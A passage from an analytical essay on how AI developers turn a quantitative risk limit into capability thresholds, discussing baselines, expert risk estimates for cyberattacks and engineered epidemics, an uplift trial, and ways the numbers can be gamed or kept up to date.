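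The safeguard in the illustration, security level 3, also covers only one route to harm. It protects an AI model against theft but does not stop a customer from asking the model for help with an attack. A complete example would also need a KCI threshold for misuse by customers.

### What moves the threshold

The table repeats the calculation with different numbers of attempts and different safeguards, keeping the limit at one percentage point. The last column uses the invented 50-task test.

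| Attempts a year | Attempts that get help | Baseline risk | Highest acceptable success rate with help | Hardest task allowed without more safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 2.0% | 0.151% | 25 |
| 40 | 40 | 3.9% | 0.126% | 18 |
| 200 | 200 | 18.1% | 0.106% | 6 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.0% | 0.202% | 32 |
| 20 | 2 | 2.0% | 0.611% | No limit on this test |

When successes are rare, the added risk is roughly the number of assisted attempts multiplied by the rise in each attempt's chance of success. If the added risk is limited to one percentage point, that chance can rise by about 0.05 points with 20 attempts, but by only about 0.005 points with 200.

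The right capability threshold can therefore change while the AI model stays the same. An AI model that raises the success rate to 0.151% is just acceptable when attackers make 20 attempts a year. If they make 40, it adds almost two percentage points to the yearly risk, and if they make 200, it adds about eight. A developer that kept its threshold at task 25 would then be allowing far more risk than it had agreed to, and no test of the AI model would reveal this. The developer would have to track the number of attempts and redo the calculation when it changed.

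The cause of the extra attempts also matters. In the table, attacks become more common for reasons unrelated to the AI model, so the baseline rises too. If the AI model itself led to 10 new attempts a year on top of the original 20, the risk would rise from 1.98% to 2.96%, using up nearly the whole limit even if the AI model made no attempt more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers and their chance of success separately. They acknowledge leaving out the link between the two, although more people would probably try if success became easier.

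Better safeguards let a more capable AI model stay under the risk limit. If they block help for 10 of the 20 attempts, the success rate p for the other 10 can be as high as about 0.202%, from 0.999¹⁰ × (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.9702. The threshold then moves from task 25 to task 32. If safeguards block help for 18 attempts, even a model that solves all 50 tasks stays under the limit, and the developer needs a harder test to find the threshold.

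These figures overstate how much safeguards reduce risk, because they rest on the assumption that blocked attackers are no different from those who get through. The attackers who get through are probably more skilled and more likely to succeed, so blocking half of the attempts may remove much less than half of the added risk. A developer therefore needs to know how skilled the blocked attackers are, as well as how many are blocked.

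Anterola and colleagues use a similar shortcut, with one multiplier for each way of releasing an AI model. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and less than 1 for restricted access. It can be more than 1 for open weights, because users can copy the AI model and remove its protections. Their finding that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of public access comes from dividing $1 billion by the $67.9 billion they estimate for public access.

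### Dividing one limit among several harms

The calculation so far gives the whole limit to one kind of cyberattack. A developer with a single limit for all severe harms has to divide it among domains, and US rules for space launches show how much the method of division matters. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and limits the expected number of public casualties from each one. An expected number of 30 in a million means an average of 30 casualties per million launches.

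The FAA used to allow a collective risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and explosive blast. *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards together.

The old limits added up to 90 in a million and the new one is 100 in a million, so Koessler and colleagues describe the overall limit as about the same. But the new rule gave launch companies more room than those totals show. A launch with a debris risk of 80 in a million failed under the old rules even if its other risks were almost zero, but it passes under the new one. The FAA also rounds estimates to one significant figure, because it considers them too uncertain for more precision. A launch with a total risk of 149 in a million therefore rounds down to 100 in a million and passes without a waiver. With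 rounding, the highest total that passes rose by about two-thirds.

The FAA based its change partly on the US Air Force's decision to relax the same limit after more than 5,000 launches. AI developers have no comparable record from which to judge whether their shares are too generous or too strict.

Separate shares suit capability thresholds better than a pooled limit does, because each threshold then depends only on its own risk model. With a pooled limit, the developer would have to lower its cyber threshold if its estimate of biological risk rose, even though nothing about cyberattacks had changed. The drawback of fixed shares is that a developer can't use the unused part of one domain's share to offset a high risk in another.

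A scenario that represents only part of a domain should get only part of the domain's share, so Murray and colleagues first ask how the modelled scenario relates to the wider domain and then scale the limit down to match. If the developer in the example gave half of its one-point limit to this kind of cyberattack, the highest acceptable success rate would fall from 0.151% to about 0.126%, almost the same effect as doubling the number of attempts. The threshold would move from task 25 to task 17.

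Dividing a risk limit into shares can leave some risks uncounted. The FAA's rule also set separate limits for launch and re-entry, whereas some missions previously had one limit for both. ACTA, a company that commented on the proposal, objected that neither limit covered a vehicle that failed in orbit and later fell to Earth out of control. The FAA agreed that it did not regulate this risk, and explained that the law lets it license only deliberate re-entries. An AI developer could create a similar gap if two teams each assumed that the other had counted an attack combining their domains, such as a cyberattack on a laboratory that holds dangerous pathogens.

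### Which baseline?

The hardest choice in measuring marginal risk is whether the baseline should include AI models that other companies have already released. Suppose a competitor's model already raises the success rate in the example to 0.2%, and a developer wants to release an equally capable one. The new model adds about 1.9 percentage points of risk compared with a world without AI, which exceeds the limit, but almost none compared with the world as it is.

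The argument for including competitors' AI models is that restraint does little if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. The same argument is behind the clauses that let companies relax their safeguards after a competitor's release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies it to open-weight AI models, and treats the added risk as minimal when a release only copies abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. It recommends the most intensive checks for open releases that exceed the best closed AI models, and lighter ones for releases well below them. It also acknowledges that a comparison at the time of release does not show how much harm may follow later.

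The problem is the risk creep mentioned earlier, because the baseline then rises with every release. In the example, suppose five developers release AI models in turn, each adding exactly one percentage point to the risk it finds. Every developer stays within its limit, but the yearly chance of a successful attack rises from 2% to 7%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that risk could grow exponentially in this way. It highlights open weights, because a company can withdraw a closed AI model but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. This also weakens the case for treating a closed competitor as a permanent part of the baseline. If the competitor later withdrew its AI model or improved its safeguards, an open model released against that baseline would still be available.

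Some companies use a fixed comparison. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 framework compares help with biological threats against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Ziosi and colleagues list other baselines in use, including human performance, competitors' AI models and the company's own previous AI model. The last is especially weak because a developer can raise its own baseline by releasing another model.

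A fixed baseline becomes harder to estimate over time. Nobody can observe how many cyberattacks would happen today if language models did not exist, so the developer has to guess both N and p₀. It also has to keep updating them for changes unrelated to AI, such as a new war or better security software. Otherwise it would blame its AI model for attacks that would have happened anyway. Fixing the baseline should mean choosing which AI tools to exclude, while still accounting for everything else that has changed since 2021.

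The baseline could also include AI models that developers expect competitors to release soon. Koessler and colleagues point out that every company could then behave recklessly because it expected the others to do the same. They do not choose between the baselines, but they ask whoever sets the limit to define one clearly.

A limit on the total risk added by all AI models would prevent the steady rise, but no developer could apply it alone. In the formula, L would be the part of the limit that other companies had not used, which could already be zero. Someone would have to decide how much of the total each company may use, and a company deciding this for itself would have an incentive to claim a large share.

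## Can risk be estimated well enough to set a threshold?

The calculation in the last section needs estimates of how much an AI model helps an attacker, how many people would attack, and how much damage a successful attack would do. Since 2025, researchers have produced such estimates for cyberattacks and engineered epidemics. The researchers mostly expect more capable models to bring more risk, but the range around a single estimate often spans a factor of 50 or more. In the largest laboratory experiment so far, AI models helped novices less than most forecasters had expected.

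### Estimates for cyberattacks

SaferAI began with a small pilot, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). It asked cybersecurity experts about one step of an attack on an S&P 500 company, in which a criminal group creates and deploys malware. Professional forecasters had earlier put the chance of success at 25% without AI. In much the same procedure as in the last section, the experts estimated the chance again for five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty, each time supposing that the group had help from an AI that could solve the task. The fastest human team had solved the easiest task in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours.

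The experts thought that models available at the time would raise the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. SaferAI invited 20 people, but only seven answered all the questions, and the researchers then discarded answers from two who had misread what they were asked. The workshop lasted two hours.

The experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that few criminals know how to use a model well, and that the puzzles were too neat to be good evidence about real malware, which has to handle many connected problems at once. The final answers averaged about 42% in the first group and 28% in the second for the second-easiest task, and about 58% and 33% for the second-hardest.

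This disagreement could greatly change where a developer sets a capability threshold. Suppose a developer's risk limit allowed the malware step to succeed at most 35% of the time. According to the group that expected models to help a lot, the developer would need more safeguards for any model that could solve the second task, which took the fastest human team 42 minutes. According to the sceptical group, a model could solve the fourth task, which took four hours, and stay within the limit. More careful testing would not settle this, because the groups disagreed about what the test results mean.

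In December 2025, SaferAI extended the method to whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Nine of the 43 experts approached worked on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Each had to give up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with a range and a reason for every one. Repeating this for every scenario would have been too much work, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts and estimate all nine scenarios. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

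Expected yearly losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers had unrestricted access to the best models of the time, and fell in the other two. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the fall. The simulated experts assumed that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates they had been shown, which lowered the average, so part of the apparent drop in risk came from how they handled uncertainty.

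In the ransomware scenario, human and simulated experts' estimates of the chance that each step succeeds differed by only 6% on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. These differences multiplied through the model, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large.

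The human experts also disagreed most about quantities, and the disagreement grew as the tasks became harder. Some of this may be an artefact, because a probability cannot exceed 100% while the number of attackers has no upper limit. Some individual answers were also odd. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently having ignored it, and another gave the same answer for every task. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions for now.

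### Estimates for epidemics

The biological studies estimate the yearly chance of an epidemic, and then how a stated AI capability would change it. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

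*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for GovAI, covers a narrower danger, an epidemic that an individual or very small group starts deliberately. Righetti's model has six parts: the number of people at each level of education, the share who could make a virus, the share who could avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. He estimated these from past cases, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) then reviewed the report and gave their own estimates.

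Righetti defined his capability thresholds so that researchers could test them. A model crosses the first if, in a randomised trial, it enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. It crosses the second if it helps write attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. The table shows the yearly chance of an epidemic if a model crossed both, alongside FRI's result, with 90% ranges in brackets.

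| Who made the estimate | Capability assumed | Yearly chance without it | Yearly chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI's median expert | Several, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Righetti | Both of his thresholds | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers, median | Both of his thresholds | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

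The central estimates are within a factor of three of each other, closer than one might expect for an event with so little history. But the reviewers were commenting on Righetti's report, so his figures may have anchored theirs. Murray and colleagues see the same danger in their own expert reviews. The ranges are a better guide to how much anyone knows. If a developer's limit were a 1% yearly chance of such an epidemic, Righetti's central estimate would be at the limit, while the top of his range would be 13 times higher.

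Another problem with FRI's study is that most participants expected models to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study. The participants' forecast of what this capability would do is less reassuring because they were badly wrong about when it would arrive.

Larger panels have since been asked different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. The experts estimated how severe the harm from each of many AI risks would be over five years, in two scenarios. These estimates can help a government decide which risks to worry about, but a developer setting a capability threshold would also need to know how a particular level of ability changes the harm.

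### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured what these panels had to guess. The trial ran between June and August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. One group of 76 could search the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

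The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus. Four people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. They also tended to get further through each procedure. They struggled to assemble DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source.

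Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had designed it assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard power calculation, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

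After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI help made novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely). They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 86%.

FRI had asked 77 people to predict the main result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%. Virologists, who know the laboratory work best, predicted 30% and 40%, but there were only 17 of them and the differences between groups could be due to chance.

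The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed with AI. Their prediction that AI would roughly double the success rate is harder to dismiss, because the trial's interval for the main measure runs from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. The trial gives little reason to trust expert guesses about uplift, but it does not prove that uplift is small. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop report published in September 2026, still treats as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a given capability helps with a particular step of an attack.

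The trial also leaves out much of what matters to a real attacker. Participants received their materials and a working laboratory, and did not have to combine the steps into one project. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. Most importantly, the models are now old. Most sessions used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and other models of the time, GPT-5 was added only in the last weeks, and developers have since released several stronger generations. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case. A developer that uses them to set a threshold for 2026 models has to assume either that uplift has stayed the same or that it has grown by an amount nobody has measured.

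### What the interval does to a threshold

The invented example from the last section shows how much the interval matters. With 20 attempts a year, the limit of one percentage point allowed a model to make each attempt up to about 1.5 times as likely to succeed. For simplicity, the table applies the trial's range for a typical task to the whole attempt, although a real attack involves many tasks.

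| Point in the trial's range | Effect on chance of success | Change in yearly risk | Safeguards needed to stay within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0.74 times | −0.5 points | None |
| Central estimate | 1.42 times | +0.8 points | None |
| Upper end | 2.62 times | +3.1 points | Block help for at least 14 of the 20 attempts |

The same experiment can justify releasing the model with no extra safeguards or require the developer to block most misuse, depending on which end of the range the developer uses. That choice matters more than any plausible change in the limit. At the upper end, even tripling the limit to three points would not quite allow a release without extra safeguards.

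*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes this choice for risk assessments generally. Using the upper bound deliberately overestimates the risk out of caution, while using the lower bound avoids unnecessary requirements but underestimates the risk. Neither is a statistical mistake, but choosing between them means judging which error is worse, so a risk threshold with no rule for handling uncertainty is missing part of its value judgement.

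### Which link is weakest?

To estimate deaths from a test result, a risk model has to connect the test score to real uplift, the uplift to the number of attempts, and the attempts to harm. The link from uplift to attempts is probably the weakest, although the link from test scores to uplift has attracted more criticism.

The criticism is fair. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, questioned whether companies' biology tests show how much a model would help amateurs, and Hong and colleagues cite them on the tests' limited ability to capture hands-on skill. The trial supports these doubts. The novices could use o3, which had matched the virologists in FRI's study. FRI's experts had associated that result, together with other capabilities, with a fivefold rise in the risk of an epidemic, yet novices with access to o3 were no more likely to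 finish the core tasks. Researchers can better establish how test scores relate to the help novices get by running larger trials with newer models and comparing the results with the scores. But such trials are slow and expensive, and they can't measure models that don't exist yet.

Nobody can run a trial to find out how many people would attempt an attack, and attackers do not publish their plans. Murray and colleagues found that even for cybercrime, data on failed attempts and the number of attackers are scarce. For epidemics, Righetti had to estimate rates from very few cases. He assumed that in a given year about 0.3 in a million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try to make a virus, and that AI would raise the rate among science graduates from about 0.03 to 0.06 in a million. If the true rates were three times higher, the yearly risk would roughly triple.

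These rates also explain why risk does not rise in proportion to uplift. In Righetti's model, AI raises the number of people able to make a virus about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected risk to rise even less relative to uplift. Asked to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they raised their estimate of the chance of a large outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. The survey also counted outbreaks from laboratory accidents, which novices with AI would affect much less, and this accounts for some of the difference from Righetti's model.

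When Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the actual trial results, 30 of the 65 who replied did not change their outbreak estimate, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1% in the original survey, a 200-fold spread, and narrowed considerably in the second. But the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so they may have agreed more without being more accurate. The people who had predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18%, close to everyone else's. Knowing more about laboratory skill seems to have resolved little of the disagreement about outbreaks.

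The last link, from attempts to the harm they cause, is very uncertain if the limit is a number of deaths. Righetti's estimate of deaths in a successful epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million. The uncertainty matters much less if the developer instead limits the chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, because almost every epidemic in his range would count. The problem is harder to reduce in models of cyber risk, because a few enormous attacks may cause much of the damage, and SaferAI asks experts for averages, which makes such rare disasters hard to judge.

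Murray and colleagues found that the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack contributed about equally to the uncertainty in their cyber estimates, which is some evidence against singling out one link. But the first two together determine the number of attempts, so that link would account for more of the uncertainty than either of the others.

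### The dispute over precise numbers

Besides wide ranges, critics object to weak evidence and false precision. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the early studies and found them immature, often speculative, and limited in method and transparency. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes in its subtitle how "speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". On this view, someone puts a number on a guess, a policy paper cites the number without its range, and officials then treat it as a measurement. That essay is about human extinction, for which there are no past cases. Estimates of ransomware losses have a firmer basis, and estimates for epidemics fall somewhere in between.

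An essay in the Breakthrough Journal (2026) makes a related complaint, comparing the debate with earlier predictions of environmental catastrophe. Its two writers, who say they have no special expertise in AI, want people to examine the pathways to disaster and the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims". This is a good argument against asking experts for a single probability of doom, but a weaker one against Righetti's kind of model, which sets out the pathway and lets readers change each assumption.

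In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that probability is often the wrong tool. He imagines someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. That person could reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But only one side is known to have a star, and as many as four could have one. A single probability doesn't show the difference between what the evidence supports and what it cannot rule out.

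Lohn applies this to an expert who puts the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 25%. The expert might have strong evidence that it probably won't happen, or almost no evidence either way. A policymaker should treat these cases differently, so he recommends also asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. Lohn accepts that probability often works for cyber intrusions, which are common enough for statistics. AI-assisted epidemics have no past cases to count, so someone who relied only on counting would put the chance at zero, and anyone who gives a higher figure has to start from a prior judgement.

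Defenders of risk estimates, such as Campos and colleagues, reply that a developer with no stated risk limit still sets one implicitly. Suppose a developer publishes no risk estimate and requires extra safeguards only when a model enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus. By Righetti's estimates, a model just short of that point that also helped with attack plans could add nearly 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, or about 12,000 expected deaths a year. If those estimates are wrong, the developer is accepting a different amount of risk.

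A written estimate also helps people find out why they disagree. SaferAI's pilot revealed that its experts were divided over whether hacking puzzles provide much evidence about real malware. If they had only been asked whether a model gave "meaningful" help, both groups could have said yes and meant different things.

This reply shows that judgement is unavoidable, but not that a number improves it. None of these studies tested whether people set better thresholds with a numerical estimate than with a carefully argued verbal one. The critics are also right that people can trust a number more than they should. The danger is greatest when a developer reports only the central estimate, since the ranges in these studies are usually the most informative part.

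The estimates are good enough to apply some risk limits. If a developer would accept at most a one-in-a-million rise in the yearly chance of an epidemic, none of the estimates in the first table would allow a model that meets Righetti's thresholds to go without safeguards. All of them would allow it under a limit of 20% a year. For limits between about 0.1% and 13%, the answer depends on whose estimate the developer uses and which part of its range. A developer could still get a definite answer by deciding beforehand which percentile to compare with its limit. With a limit of 1% a year, Righetti's two thresholds are almost exactly where his median would put them, but his 95th percentile would require safeguards for much less capable models. That percentile is 1.4% even without AI help, so a developer that used it would have to apply the limit only to the added risk, or no model could pass.

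## How could the risk number lose its effect, and what would prevent that?

Even if a developer decides in advance which percentile of a risk estimate counts, its risk limit can still have no effect on its capability thresholds. Something similar happened in Norway's offshore oil industry. Norwegian regulations require each operator to write its own limits on the risk of major accidents, and the industry treats the limits as absolute. In *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria*, a presentation for Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority, Ersdal says that companies often run risk analyses just to compare the results with these limits, although the results are clearly well within them. He calls this "trivial" verification, and would rather they used the analyses to understand and reduce the risk.

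Ersdal's explanation is that a weak limit makes commercial sense, because an accident often costs society more than it costs the company. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, argue that the industry should not choose the limit. In a two-tier scheme for AI, however, even a regulator's strict limit could have no effect, because the developer still has to turn it into a capability threshold.

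### Overriding the estimate

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al.) gives two reasons why a company might keep a capability threshold that its own estimates show to be too lax: the capabilities may bring substantial benefits, or the company may have good reasons to think the estimates unreliable. Either reason can be sound, but a company could cite at least one of them in almost every case, because any capability worth selling has benefits and no current estimate of AI risk meets aviation's standards of reliability.

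Koessler and colleagues say that whoever sets the limit should weigh the benefits and accept a higher limit where they are greater. A developer that does this and then overrides the limit because of the same benefits has counted them twice. So it seems that only benefits the developer did not know about when it set the limit should justify an override.

The obvious remedy is to make the developer explain its decisions. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company could have to notify its board or the regulator if a release would exceed a risk threshold, and that the board or regulator might be able to veto the release. The same rule could cover a decision to keep a lax capability threshold. Requiring only written reasons would achieve little, because a company can always produce them. Notifying the board would do more, but the board shares the company's commercial interests. Campos and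 colleagues therefore also want a chief risk officer who makes no risk decisions, and auditors who are independent of the teams they check. They warn that risk management can become "purely performative" without regular independent checks.

A regulator could judge some of a developer's reasons for dismissing a risk estimate better than the developer's board could. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about malicious actors. If a developer dismisses an estimate because it assumes too many attackers, a government may be able to check that claim.

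A veto, though, would come close to letting the estimate determine the threshold, which GovAI wanted to avoid while estimates are so poor. Much of this problem would go away if the developer needed permission only to keep a threshold more lenient than its estimates call for, and could keep a stricter one without asking anyone. Bad estimates could still cause unnecessary caution, but they could not weaken a threshold by themselves.

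### Shading the estimate

A developer that cannot change its risk limit can still lower its risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that a developer can use the uncertainty in the estimation process to get the result it wants, with "an added veneer of plausibility".

Small adjustments to the estimates behind the risk number are enough to make it lose its effect. In the invented cyberattack from earlier, the probabilities of the four steps multiplied to 0.1%. Lowering each probability by a fifth would reduce the product by 59%, and none of the four estimates would look unreasonable.

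Koessler and colleagues suggest requiring outside assessors and asking different people about different steps. Separate assessors would estimate how much a model helps with each step of a biological attack: conceiving it, acquiring materials, growing the agent, formulating it and releasing it. No assessor would see the total, so none could adjust an answer to bring the total under the limit.

Separate estimates can introduce an error, even if everyone is honest. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and complete each of the five steps 90% of the time, while the other half are unskilled and complete each step 10% of the time. An assessor who looks at only one step would correctly say that attackers complete it 50% of the time on average. Multiplying five such estimates gives about a 3% chance of completing all five steps. The true figure is about 30%, because attackers who complete one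 step are mostly skilled and so will probably complete the next. Anterola and colleagues avoid this error in their biological model by fixing the type of attacker before estimating each step. Assessors working separately would need instructions to do the same.

The developer may also choose the scenarios, the assumed number of attackers and the assessors. Ziosi and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to get really independent outside assessment without creating new dependencies. Koessler and colleagues accept that a regulator may have to produce its own estimates to check a company's, which would take considerable effort and expertise.

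### Using the uncertainty

Even an honest developer's estimates can span a range so wide that almost any threshold is consistent with it. For example, the cyber model by Anterola and colleagues starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every dollar figure in the model scales with that baseline. Under the central estimate, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of public access. That figure becomes about 7% at the low end of the range and 0.7% at the high end.

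Some decisions don't depend on which estimate is used. Giving the public access to such a model exceeds the $1 billion benchmark across the whole range. Giving access only to vetted customers stays below the benchmark at the central and low figures, but Anterola and colleagues no longer treat that result as secure near the top. A risk limit can therefore rule out the most dangerous choices but have little effect on the choices developers are most likely to argue about.

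One remedy is a safety margin, where the developer sets its capability threshold below the point at which the estimated risk reaches the limit. The EU's Code of Practice requires a margin, but Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave it out. Another remedy is to compare the upper end of the estimated range with the limit. A developer that gathered better evidence could then narrow the range and set a higher threshold, whereas a fixed margin stays the same whatever the evidence. But this rule also gives the developer a reason to report a narrower range than the evidence supports.

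An upper-end rule has to specify whether developers should use the upper end of each input or of the final risk estimate. Suppose a risk model multiplies four independent inputs, each of which could plausibly be three times higher or lower than its central value. Multiplying the four upper ends gives a risk 81 times higher than the central estimate. Combining the ranges properly gives an upper end only about nine times higher, assuming the usual bell-shaped spread on a logarithmic scale, because four independent inputs are unlikely all to be high at once. The first method could make the limit impossible to meet, which would give developers a good excuse for ignoring the rule. Anterola and colleagues have not yet combined their ranges, so their cyber model has no overall upper end to use.

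Ziosi and colleagues also mention robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning. Planners test each option against many plausible futures instead of relying on one estimate. An AI developer could test several candidate capability thresholds against hundreds of combinations of inputs, and choose one that keeps risk under the limit in most of them. Someone would still have to decide what share counts as "most", and the method is largely untested for frontier AI.

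Ersdal doubts that a numeric limit suits this situation. When engineers understand a technology very well, he argues, regulators can replace the number with specific technical requirements. When knowledge is weak, as with prototypes and unproven methods, an analysis can give insight and help compare alternatives, but only qualitative criteria make sense, together with caution and designs that can withstand surprises. Numbers are most useful between these two extremes. By this standard, a number might suit ordinary cybercrime but almost certainly not AI-assisted epidemics. But a developer's biological threshold would imply some level of risk even without a number.

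### Choosing the threshold first

A developer might also pick the capability threshold it wants and then find assumptions that connect it to the risk limit. In the invented example, 20 attempts a year and a limit of one percentage point put the threshold at task 25 of the 50-task hacking test. If the developer preferred task 40, where the experts estimated a 0.30% chance of success, it could move the threshold there by changing any one of three assumptions.

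| Assumption | Risk added by a model at task 40 |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 3.9 points |
| Safeguards block help for 15 of the 20 attempts | 0.98 points |
| Attackers make 5 attempts a year, not 20 | 0.99 points |
| Experts put the chance of success at 0.15%, not 0.30% | 0.98 points |

Each change produces a derivation that ends at task 40, and outsiders would struggle to refute any of them. The published document would look the same as if the developer had started with the limit.

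Fitting inputs to a known total can be legitimate. Anterola and colleagues divided their $500 billion baseline among ten kinds of attack. They say that the ten figures are therefore not independent evidence, and that the large share assigned to low-skilled crime is a modelling choice. Without that disclosure, readers could easily mistake the figures for independent findings.

The remedy is to publish the limit and its derivation before anyone knows how the model performs. Campos and colleagues want developers to do this work in the planning phase, partly because commercial pressure grows as a release date approaches. Anterola and colleagues would also fix the number of test attempts, the computing budget and the test setup in advance, because under their rule a single success is enough to cross the threshold.

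A developer that publishes early may still be able to predict the result. Campos and colleagues expect developers to forecast which thresholds the next model will cross, so that safeguards are ready in time. The forecasts would use scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from the resources used to train it. A developer could use the same forecast to place its threshold just above the next model's expected score. The best protection is probably for someone else to supply the inputs that the developer cannot measure, such as the number of attackers. A developer could also publish the thresholds that would follow from a limit ten times stricter or looser. If the thresholds were the same under all three limits, readers would know that the limit wasn't affecting them.

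Some derivations may be unsafe to publish in full, since an attacker could learn from a detailed biological risk model which steps are hardest and where AI helps most. A regulator or outside auditor could read the full version, but the public would then have to trust them.

### Never looking again

Even a sound derivation goes out of date, as it did in the invented example when the number of attacks doubled, but nothing in the arithmetic requires anyone to redo it.

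A scheduled review is the simplest remedy, and the EU's Code of Practice requires one at least once a year. Campos and colleagues want developers to repeat capability tests both at fixed intervals and whenever the computing power used in training has grown by a set proportion. The same two triggers could apply to reviews of the derivation. But a developer can easily finish a review by just stating that the threshold remains appropriate. The review would be more informative if the developer had to rerun the calculation with new inputs and publish the old and new results side by side.

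Campos and colleagues also propose that developers watch for misuse after release, using records of how customers use the model. If serious incidents caused by AI passed a set level, the developer would have to add safeguards. This is useful for common crimes, but successful attacks are a poor signal when the harm is rare. The example's baseline risk of 2% a year means about one successful attack every 50 years, so a developer that waited for one could rely on a bad threshold for decades. Counting attempts and near misses would give an earlier warning, and Koessler and colleagues call for more of this data.

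A developer's records would miss attackers who use stolen copies, open-weight models or a competitor's product. Governments and security companies see more of these attacks, but Ziosi and colleagues describe monitoring after release as still largely voluntary, fragmented and poorly standardised. Whoever collects the data, the level that triggers a new derivation has to be set in advance. Otherwise the developer can watch attacks increase and decide each time that the increase is too small to matter.

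### Is a number that rarely decides anything worth having?

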